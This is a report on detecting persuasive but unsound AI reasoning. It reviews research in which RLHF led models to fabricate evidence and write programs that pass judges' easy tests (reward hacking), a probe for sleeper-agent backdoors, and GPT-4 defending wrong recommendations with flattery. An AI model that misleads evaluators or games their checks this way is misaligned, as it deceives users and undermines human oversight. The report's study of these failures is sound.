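# Methods for detecting persuasive but unsound reasoning from AI systems

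## What it means for an argument to persuade without being sound

Methods for detecting persuasive but unsound reasoning test for arguments that convince readers but are wrong. This report covers arguments made by AI systems, mainly large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write reports in fluent prose. People ask these systems whether a proof is correct, a treatment works or a piece of software is safe. The systems usually give reasons for their answers, and someone then has to decide whether those reasons are good.

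These tests are mainly useful when the reader can't look up the right answer. A tester may rewrite an argument as a bare list of premises, change its style, go through it step by step, rephrase or repeat the question, alter the system's written reasoning, or ask for the best case for the opposite side. These tests rely on a small set of terms, most of them much older than computers.

### Valid and sound arguments

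An argument is a set of premises that a person or an AI system offers in support of a conclusion. In a deductive argument, the premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines such an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can have false premises. For example, it is valid to argue that every toaster can travel through time because all toasters are made of gold and anything made of gold can travel through time. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises, so its conclusion is always true.

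An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. While John Paul II was pope, someone could have argued that all popes live at the Vatican, that he lived there, and that he was therefore a pope. The premises and conclusion were all true, but the reasoning was invalid. The same form of argument would prove that the Earth is a basketball, since all basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

Most arguments about drugs, policies or experiments have premises that make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, so they are not deductive. Logicians rate these arguments as strong or weak. *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a strong argument with true premises is usually called "cogent". Course notes from Texas A&M University give roughly this example: vandals hit ninety percent of the cars in a parking lot last night, Michael's car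 was in the lot, so they hit Michael's car. A cogent argument like this can still have a false conclusion, because Michael's car may be among the ten percent the vandals missed. Unlike validity, strength comes in degrees, so it matters how confidently the arguer states the conclusion. The premises here justify saying that vandals very probably hit Michael's car, but not that they certainly did.

This report also uses "sound" for non-deductive arguments, calling one sound if its premises are true and make the conclusion as likely as the arguer claims. This standard differs slightly from cogency, which requires strong support. An argument with true premises that give only weak support is still sound if the arguer presents that support as weak.

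An argument can fail because a premise is false (the toasters), because the conclusion does not follow (the basketball), or because it claims more confidence than the premises allow (the certainty about Michael's car). A fact-checker who looks up every premise will find the false premise in the toaster example but miss the faulty inference in the basketball example, while a logician who checks only the form will do the reverse. Either of them may miss the overconfidence in the word "certainly".

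### A drug trial

Take a short invented case. In a trial, 1 of 1,000 patients who received a treatment fell ill, against 2 of 1,000 who did not receive it. An AI system writes:

> The treatment halved the risk of illness, so the reduction is significant. Treatments that produce a significant reduction meet the approval standard. This treatment therefore meets the approval standard.

Suppose the standard requires a reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance. Then this passage uses "significant" in two senses. In the first sentence it means "large in relative terms", which is true of a halving. In the second it means "unlikely to be due to chance". This is the fallacy of equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with an old argument that death is happiness because both are "the end of life". The word "end" means the point where life stops when applied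 to death, but life's purpose when applied to happiness.

The trial cannot support the second sense, because only three patients fell ill, and three cases cannot split more evenly than two to one. If the treatment did nothing, each of the three was as likely to be in one group as in the other, so there are eight practically equally likely ways to divide them. One of these puts none of the three in the treated group, and three put exactly one there. A useless treatment would therefore do this well or better in half of all such trials, whereas researchers commonly want that probability to be below 5 percent.

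The flaw in the argument depends on what "significant" means. If it means "large" throughout, the argument is valid but its second sentence is false, because the standard does not admit a treatment merely for a large relative reduction. If it means "unlikely to be chance" throughout, the second sentence is true but the first is unjustified, because a halving can easily be chance. A reader can accept every sentence only by switching from the first meaning to the second, and then the conclusion does not follow, because no premise says that a large reduction is unlikely to be chance.

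The argument also involves some overconfidence. "The treatment halved the risk" presents a difference between two tiny counts as an effect of the treatment, and one more case among the treated patients would have erased that difference. These flaws don't show that the treatment is useless, because a bad argument for a conclusion isn't evidence against it. A larger trial might still show that the treatment works.

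### Persuasion and sophistry

Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves a judge towards its conclusion. The judge is the person or AI model that decides whether an argument or answer is right. If a reviewer gave the treatment a 30 percent chance of meeting the standard before reading the AI's case and an 80 percent chance afterwards, the case moved the reviewer by 50 percentage points, whether or not it was sound. A statistician might not have moved at all, because persuasiveness, unlike soundness, depends on the reader.

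Sophistry is reasoning that persuades although it is unsound. Clark and Bringsjord (2024), in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, use an older, narrower meaning based on the Greek sophists, whom they regard as people who argued to persuade whether or not the conclusion was true. Their definition requires a persuader who wants an audience to believe something and who knows that the argument is, or could quite possibly be, invalid or have false premises. They argue that chatbots are not sophists by this definition, because a language model processes numbers and has no beliefs or intentions. In their view, it can produce sophisms but is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter, someone with no concern for the truth.

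They consider the objection that the same reasoning would deny beliefs to human beings, and reply that people have propositions in mind before they speak. That reply looks less secure now that many models write out long stretches of working before they answer, though whether such text expresses beliefs is disputed. A judge does not have to settle that dispute, because the drug argument fails in the same place whether its writer was lying, careless or incapable of either. The wider meaning of sophistry therefore leaves intention out. There is a partial precedent in Aristotle, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considered a refutation sophistical when its proof, or the contradiction it is supposed to establish, is only apparent. One can find that out without knowing the speaker's motives.

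Clark had earlier built a program to practise sophistry in the full sense. The "lying machine", which he described in 2010, uses a psychological theory of human reasoning to predict which invalid steps an audience will accept. One of its devices comes from a puzzle about a hand of cards, in which exactly one of these two statements is true: "if there is a king in the hand, there is an ace" and "if there is no king in the hand, there is an ace". In some studies every participant concluded that there is an ace, but there cannot be one. One of the statements must be false, and an if–then statement, as logicians usually read it, is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second part of both statements is "there is an ace", so there is no ace.

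Clark and Bringsjord report two experiments with the program. Clark used some problems that the psychological theory predicts people will answer correctly and an equal number that it predicts they will get wrong. People who worked unaided were 22.2 percentage points less accurate on the second kind. Among people who read the machine's arguments, which were valid for the first kind of problem and sophistical for the second, the gap was 68.3 points. A further group read bad arguments written by hand, and its gap was 32.1 points, which was not reliably different from the unaided group's. In the second experiment, participants saw two competing arguments for each problem, so the machine's sophisms appeared beside valid arguments for the right answer. The gap was still 54.8 points, and participants were as confident on the problems they got wrong as on those they got right.

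The figures are good evidence that a reader can feel sure of having followed an argument that is invalid, and that a correct argument next to it may not help. They do not measure how often ordinary arguments mislead people, because Clark chose problems on which intuition goes wrong.

### Invariance and sensitivity

A judge's conviction may be a poor guide to whether an argument is sound, so a tester needs another way to detect unsound arguments. The usual approach is to change the argument or question and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The verdict should stay the same when only the form changes (invariance), but should change when the content changes in a way that affects soundness (sensitivity). A reformulation test changes the form of an argument or question and checks whether the verdict stays the same.

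V(*a*) is a judge's verdict on an argument *a*, f(*a*) is the same argument in different words, and g(*a*) is a version with different content. Invariance requires that V(f(*a*)) = V(*a*). Sensitivity requires that V(g(*a*)) ≠ V(*a*) whenever exactly one of *a* and g(*a*) is sound.

A sound counterpart to the drug argument could cite a trial with 100,000 patients in each group, in which 100 treated and 200 untreated patients fell ill. The ratio is the same as before, but if the treatment did nothing, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten million trials. An argument that cites these figures and uses "significant" to mean "unlikely to be chance" throughout is sound under the standard assumed above. A good judge accepts this argument and rejects the original, whether the prose is plain or polished.

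Passing an invariance test shows only that the particular change of form did not sway the judge. It does not show whether the judge noticed the argument's faults, so it cannot prove the argument sound. For example, a judge who accepts everything always passes, because V(f(*a*)) and V(*a*) are both "accept" for every argument and every rewording, yet this judge also accepts the original drug argument. A judge who rejects everything always passes too.

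A sensitivity test exposes both of these judges, but it works only for the content that the tester alters. Suppose a reviewer checks only whether fewer treated than untreated patients fell ill. The reviewer accepts the argument from the large trial, and correctly rejects it if the tester reverses the figures so that 200 treated and 100 untreated patients fell ill. Rewording the argument doesn't change the verdict. This reviewer passes both an invariance test and a sensitivity test but will still accept the equivocation about the small trial. To detect this failure, the tester has to vary what is actually wrong with that argument, for instance by shrinking the large trial while keeping the ratio the same.

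What counts as form is also not always obvious. In the drug argument, "large" is a fair synonym for "significant" only in the first sentence. An editor who also uses it in the second turns an equivocation into a false premise, perhaps believing that only the wording has changed. So when the judge's verdict changes after a rewording, the tester still has to find out whether the form swayed the judge or the editor changed the content.

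### Misses and false alarms

A miss is an unsound argument or wrong answer that passes a test. A false alarm is a sound argument or right answer that the test flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 arguments are unsound, and that a test flags 80 of those 100 along with 90 of the 900 sound ones. That makes 20 misses and 90 false alarms. Fewer than half of the 170 flagged arguments are unsound, and only 2.4 percent of the 830 that pass are. The last figure depends on how many of the arguments were unsound to begin with. If half of the 1,000 had been unsound, the test, with the same error rates, would have passed 100 of them along with 450 sound ones, and about 18 percent of the passing arguments would have been unsound.

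False acceptance is the judge's corresponding error of accepting a wrong answer or an unsound argument. Research papers often call its frequency the false positive rate. This term can be confusing because anyone who thinks of a test as an alarm will take a "false positive" to be a false alarm, which is the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct answer or a sound argument.

Error rates also depend on whether the experimenter scores answers or arguments. Clark and Bringsjord list fallacious arguments for true propositions among the lying machine's outputs. A test that flags one of these is right about the reasoning, but an experimenter who knows only the correct answers will record a false alarm. The same experimenter will record a miss when the test passes a sound argument from probabilities that has a false conclusion.

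### Questions without an answer key

The drug argument is a useful example because a little arithmetic refutes it, but many questions have no such easy check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Carlsmith about using AI systems to do AI safety research, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, there is a number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, evaluators face vaguer questions about what an experiment means, but new data keep correcting their ideas, and mathematical proof also helps. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, speculation about the future and certain political debates, experiments and formal methods can't help much when someone has to judge the work. People reach a view by thinking about an argument and disputing it, without a later answer to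 correct them.

Work counts as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense if there is no way to check it, however abstract or concrete the thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions and go over its mathematics. A forecast qualifies if someone has to rely on it before events settle whether it was right.

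Carlsmith thinks humans have a pretty weak record of judging conceptual work, citing mainly how widely and stubbornly people in these fields disagree. Carlsmith grants that careful thought provides some signal, and that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. But agreement is a weak safeguard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up.

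The same paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a slightly different distinction. People are good at judging whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. The problem is with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Adding more reviewers will not average out a systematic flaw. AI systems already produce compelling but false mathematical proofs, among other errors.

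A judge who can't check an argument directly must rely on signs such as detail and consistency, and how much those signs are worth depends on who produced the text. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a police investigator believes a suspect's detailed, coherent alibi partly because the suspect could hardly have invented one so consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Language models fall short of superintelligence, but they can write a long, orderly case with little effort, so length and order count for less than they would from a human author.

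Methods for detecting unsound arguments need testing themselves, which is difficult on conceptual questions because nobody can say for certain which arguments a good method should flag. Carlsmith suggests that researchers deliberately write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who cannot spot the mistakes unaided, and see whether a given method helps them do so. This tests the method's sensitivity, since the researchers know which mistakes it should catch. But the planted mistakes are limited to ones the researchers thought of, and Bowkis and colleagues expect many AI errors not to resemble human errors. If they are right, a method could catch every planted mistake and still miss those that a model makes on its own.

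## How AI systems come to give convincing wrong answers

AI models make many convincing mistakes that nobody deliberately trained them to make. One suspected cause is a common training method in which people reward the answers they approve of. When people can't tell whether an answer is right, they can only reward it based on whether it seems right.

### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read samples of a language model's answers and mark each one as right or wrong, or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. The language model generates many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

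Suppose each rater has three minutes to compare two answers about the earlier drug trial, which had three cases of illness. One answer states that the treatment halved the risk and so meets the approval standard. The other states that three cases are too few to tell. A hurried rater may well prefer the firm conclusion. The reward model receives only the two texts and the rater's choice, so it may learn to give high scores to firm conclusions that include a number. The language model will then produce more of these, about other drugs as well, although nobody asked for misleading answers.

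A little algebra shows how strong this pressure can be. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (false acceptance). The judge's overall approval rate is then

*A* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose 50 percent of a model's answers are correct (*p*), and a judge approves 80 percent of the correct answers (*t*) and 40 percent of the wrong ones (*f*). The judge then approves 60 percent of all answers. If the wrong answers become more convincing and *f* rises to 65 percent, approval rises to 72.5 percent with no gain in accuracy. With *f* still at 40 percent, the model would need to raise its accuracy to about 81 percent to get the same approval. More convincing wrong answers also reduce the reward for accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds *t* − *f* points of approval,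 which falls from 0.4 to 0.15 as *f* rises from 40 to 65 percent. Whether training mostly raises *p* or *f* depends on which is easier for the model to change.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in terms of three rewards. The oracle reward measures what developers really want, such as correctness. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time, and the proxy reward is the reward model's imitation of that judgment. Training raises the proxy reward but may not raise the oracle reward, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

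Reward hacking doesn't always fool people. In one older case, a model trained on an automatic score for summaries wrote text that people could barely read. Sophistry also requires human ratings to rise. This could happen if the reward model has copied its weaknesses from people, but it isn't guaranteed, because the language model trains against the reward model, not the people who will judge it later.

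### An experiment with timed judges

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with answer keys. One used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then write an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as right only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

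The models were small, at about seven billion parameters each. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two AI systems. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 easy tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human judges, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one human judge and another.

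The researchers had people judge answers to 250 questions per task, some produced by the model before RLHF and some after, without telling them which was which. For QuALITY, they hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

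| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | False acceptance, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups. False acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS (written as "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's summary), so judges accepted wrong answers about 60 percent more often in both cases. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance.

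This experiment measures both persuasion and error. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Less effort by the judges can't explain it either, because the QuALITY judges used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the APPS judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

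The judges' comments give some idea of what changed. The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one later example, it was asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. It wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money, and supported this with a fabricated passage full of economic statistics. The judge agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. The model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it defended the same option throughout, which left fewer contradictions for judges to find.

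The programs changed in a similar way. After RLHF, wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the problem's full test set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the judge's first test. The programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own simple tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing tests of that kind.

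For comparison, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy went up, and false acceptance rose far less. On QuALITY, the arguments were often unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was responsible.

### A detector for planted deception

Looking inside a model might help testers find misleading answers. This worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it processes text. They made the probe by comparing those numbers when the model answered "yes" and "no" to whether it was a helpful AI. The probe rated a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 99.3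 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model. They replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but the probe did little better than guessing. The earlier probe may have worked because a sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, which leaves traces the probe can pick up. A model that has drifted into writing wrong programs that pass easy tests may have nothing similar to detect. Whatever the reason, a high score on planted deception is poor evidence that a detector will work on unplanned mistakes.

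### The dispute over the training code

Another group of researchers later inspected the code for this experiment, re-ran part of it, and found that the model had little chance of working out the right answers to the QuALITY questions during RLHF. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The group used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the answer, and it classified 86 to 89 percent of them as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could score how an argument sounded but not whether the story supported it. In the algebra above, accuracy was stuck near 50 percent, and making wrong answers more convincing was one of the few ways left to earn a higher score.

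The critics then fixed one set-up, QuALITY with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, which meant switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the language model write its reasoning before its answer and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose above 70 percent, whereas it had stayed around 50 percent in the original experiment.

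When the critics left the text out again but kept their other changes, accuracy was close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had when they re-ran the original code. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy. Either the newer model or the new instructions was enough to stop accuracy from falling, but the critics didn't determine which.

The critics' case against the programming result is weaker. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the APPS problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model or the QuALITY model with the task-specific reward.

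The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long article, as earlier experiments on AI debate had done. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading laboratories can. They considered the behaviour unintended because they had not told the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, but they accepted that people could define "unintended" differently.

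This defends the reward model better than it defends the shortened stories. Real raters often can't check sources, so a reward model that can't check them either imitates those raters reasonably well (though the critics point out that judges in the debate experiments had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations). But a model that has seen only the opening of a story usually can't answer questions about the rest, however good its evaluator is. Training it this way shows what happens when being right is nearly impossible, a situation developers would normally try to avoid.

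The group's critique did not include a repeat of the study with human judges, so the higher accuracy doesn't settle whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Suppose the repaired model was wrong 28 percent of the time, and judges accepted 70.2 percent of its wrong answers, as they had in the original experiment. About 20 percent of all its answers would then be wrong and accepted. For a model that is right half the time and has the original false acceptance rate of 46.7 percent, the figure is about 23 percent. In that case, training would have slightly reduced the number of errors that judges accepted, while making each wrong answer harder to catch.

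The timed judges did accept more wrong answers after this training, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has that effect. The critics agree that the underlying incentive exists, and say it has already caused misleading behaviour in commercial products whose developers trained on users' reactions.

### Persuasion and error in newer evidence

Studies of widely used AI systems avoid the problem of unrealistic training, but they often measure only persuasion or only error.

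*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort, but did not change the recommendation. After further challenges, it combined logical argument, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. It sometimes admitted an error but described it as minor, or suggested that the consultant had failed to supply the data.

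The study measures persuasive tactics. Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended suggestions even when they were wrong, but doesn't say how often they were wrong or how often the consultants gave in. The commentator Downes doubts that the task has a correct answer, and if it doesn't, a firm defence is less troubling. Downes also points out that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4. The number of participants is slightly unclear too, since Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. The smaller figure may count only the consultants who challenged the model.

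Judging how useful the consultants' challenges were would require comparing GPT-4's replies when its recommendation was right and when it was wrong. If it defends right and wrong recommendations in the same way, its defence doesn't help a consultant tell which kind they have been given. A consultant who thought the recommendation was 60 percent likely to be right should then still think so after reading three more paragraphs of statistics, unless the statistics prove correct when checked. Walsh therefore advises users to check facts outside the chat.

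There is much better evidence on how persuasive current systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Relative to the control group, ordinary members of the public moved ratings by 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

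Much of the AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of text they write. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, whereas the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. That practice had led the debaters to include 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but it didn't significantly improve their results. It is therefore uncertain whether people are persuaded by the claims themselves or whether length and speed help in some other way.

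These ratings measure persuasion, not error, because a policy proposal has no correct answer to check against and a participant who changes their mind may have good reasons. The final experiment, in which AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children, has the same limit. But the results are relevant to the judge's task, because a reader who receives almost 300 words of facts at a time, with no wait between messages, can't check many of them before the next message arrives.

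Mathematical proofs allow a much stricter measurement of error. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models 272 proof problems at the level of advanced undergraduate or early graduate courses. A team of 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the results and passed 67.7 percent of them, allowing a small oversight but no logical error. In some of the failures, the model returned no proof. Success varied greatly by field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem about ordinary differential equations but on only 27.3 percent of those in combinatorics. Newer models may well do better.

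Many of the failed proofs were nearly right. In analysis, the models often wrote proofs with a good overall structure and a subtle mistake, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. Other proofs relied on an assumption that the problem did not grant. In a problem about arbitrary graphs (networks of points and connecting lines), models assumed that the graph was finite so that a step-by-step argument would end. Each step may follow if the graph is finite, but the proof then doesn't cover infinite graphs. In another problem, models assumed that two sets of objects matched up one to one when they were supposed to verify it, and also ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. An argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid, so a reader who checks only whether each step follows will find nothing wrong.

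The experts' grades measure error but are weak evidence of how persuasive the proofs were, because the experts caught these mistakes. Less careful judges might have missed them, and in the same study AI graders passed many of the proofs that the experts had failed. The prompt also told the models to write as a tenured professor would and to ensure "the utmost rigor and precision". The models could follow that instruction in tone and layout even where the mathematics was wrong, so a proof's professional style was little help in judging whether it was correct.

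## Restating an argument as explicit premises and a conclusion

Fluent prose can hide a gap in an argument. The author may leave out a premise, use one word in two senses, or surround a weak step with sentences that add nothing. To restate the argument, the reader lists its premises, followed by its conclusion, and defines the key terms. Teachers of critical thinking call this argument reconstruction.

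### The procedure

The tester first finds the conclusion, the claim that the rest of the text supports. Words such as "so" and "therefore" help, but they also mark intermediate conclusions. The tester then lists the stated premises, leaving out repetition and rhetoric, and adds any unstated premises the argument relies on. Finally, the tester replaces each key term with its definition everywhere it occurs and checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

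In the drug-trial argument, the conclusion is that the treatment meets the approval standard. The AI system also drew a smaller conclusion, that the reduction is significant, and its only stated reason was that the treatment halved the risk. That step needs a premise about halvings in general, which the text never states. The full list is:

1. The treatment halved the risk of illness.
2. Any reduction that halves a risk is significant. (Unstated)
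3. So the treatment produced a significant reduction. (From 1 and 2)
4. Treatments that produce a significant reduction meet the approval standard.
5. So this treatment meets the approval standard. (From 3 and 4)

This list still looks valid. The fault appears when the tester replaces "significant" with a definition.

| Meaning of "significant" | Premise 2 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Large in relative terms | Any reduction that halves a risk is large: true | Treatments that produce a large reduction meet the standard: false |
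| Unlikely to be due to chance | Any reduction that halves a risk is unlikely to be due to chance: false | Treatments that produce a reduction unlikely to be due to chance meet the standard: true |

Each meaning makes one premise false, and a reader can accept both premises only by moving from the top row to the bottom one.

The restatement makes the claim about halvings explicit, so the reader can disagree with it. The original only implied that claim with the word "so". The definition should come from outside the argument, in this case from the rules that set the approval standard. A vague synonym such as "meaningful" would fit both premises and hide the change of meaning again.

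A restatement can expose other faults. Some of the AI-written proofs described earlier assumed that a graph was finite when the problem didn't say so. A restatement would list "the graph is finite" as a premise, which a reader could check against the problem. If an argument assumes its own conclusion, the same claim appears as both a premise and the conclusion. But a restatement doesn't show whether the premises are true. Invented statistics, such as those that misled a judge in the experiment with timed readers, look just as credible in a numbered list.

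### Parallel cases

If a judge is still unsure whether the conclusion follows, the tester can keep the argument's form, change its subject, and look for a version with true premises and a false conclusion. If there is one, true premises in that form don't guarantee a true conclusion.

The best-known example is Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm described God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. Even someone who denies that God exists can understand this description, so the being exists at least in that person's mind. If it existed only there, Anselm argued, one could conceive of something greater, which is the same being existing in reality. It must therefore exist in reality. A monk named Gaunilo replied by describing an island more excellent than any other. People can understand that description too, and an island that exists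 is more excellent than one that is only imagined. By the same reasoning the island must exist, but nobody would accept that from a description alone.

Gaunilo's reply suggests that Anselm's argument contains a mistake but doesn't identify it. Defenders of Anselm say that an island could always have one more beach or fruit tree, so perhaps no island could be the greatest conceivable one, whereas knowledge or power might have a maximum. If they are right, Gaunilo's argument has a false premise that Anselm's lacks, so its failure doesn't show that Anselm's argument fails too.

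A simpler parallel shows the flaw in the drug argument without any statistics. Suppose a hospital puts identical pills in blue and red bottles and gives each colour to 1,000 randomly chosen patients. One patient in the blue group falls ill, and two in the red group do. Chance is the only explanation for the difference, because the pills are the same. But by the AI system's reasoning, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because illness is half as common in the blue group.

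### Massey's objection

An argument can have several forms, depending on how much detail the tester keeps. If each sentence is replaced by a single letter, the earlier argument that toasters can travel through time because they are made of gold has the form "*p*, *q*, therefore *r*". That form is invalid, since it also fits "snow is white, grass is green, therefore the moon is made of cheese". But the argument also has the form "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C", which is valid. An argument is valid if it has at least one valid form, even if it also has invalid ones.

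The philosopher Gerald Massey argued in 1975 that although logicians can prove an argument valid by showing that it has a valid form, they can't prove one invalid by showing that it has an invalid form, because it may also have a valid form.

An argument can have the form of a named fallacy and still be valid, so a tester who rejected every argument of that form would wrongly reject some. For example, affirming the consequent has the form "if *p* then *q*; *q*; therefore *p*". "If the drug works, patients recover; patients recovered; so the drug works" has this form and is invalid. "If it rained, then it rained and the road got wet; it rained and the road got wet; so it rained" has the same form but is valid, because its second premise already includes the conclusion.

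Finocchiaro denies this asymmetry in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*. He argues that people can justify both verdicts of validity and verdicts of invalidity to varying degrees, and that they do so with arguments that are not themselves formally valid. The drug argument gives this view some support. It appears to have a valid form, but whether it does depends on whether "significant" means the same thing throughout, which is a question about English that logic can't settle. An argument with a valid form is valid, but a judge can be wrong about whether it has that form.

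A parallel case is therefore good evidence of a fault, but not proof. A tester can check more directly by describing a situation in which the argument's own premises are true and its conclusion is false. In the drug argument, the treatment might have no effect and the three cases might have split two to one by chance. If such a situation is possible, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, whatever other forms the argument has.

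### Automatic fallacy detectors

Restating arguments by hand is slow. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding et al., 2025) reports that turning a short internet post into premises and a conclusion took about two minutes, and labelling its fallacies took another three. Having a language model check the original text for fallacies would be faster.

Xu and colleagues tested this on SmartyPat-Bench, a set of 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately bad science questions. One poster asked why meteors always land in craters, which the researchers restated as "Since we always find meteors in craters, therefore craters cause meteors." Another asked why smoking cures salmon if it is so bad for people, equivocating on the word "cures." For comparison, the researchers collected 502 logically sound sentences from ordinary web pages.

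Xu and colleagues tested nine models, which missed almost none of the fallacies but flagged many sound sentences. The models' F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.845 to 0.934. If the models missed nothing, these scores imply false-alarm rates of about 14 to 37 percent. Claude 3.7 flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. Models that wrote out their reasoning first tended to raise more false alarms. Newer models may do better. A low miss rate on jokes is weak evidence that a model would detect a subtle error in a serious report.

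The models were also worse at identifying what was wrong. On the posts that involved equivocation, their answers included that label 67 percent of the time on average, and this measure didn't penalise them for also listing wrong labels. In the drug example, a reviewer needs to know that "significant" changes meaning. A warning that the argument contains some unspecified fallacy helps little, especially when sound text often triggers the same warning.

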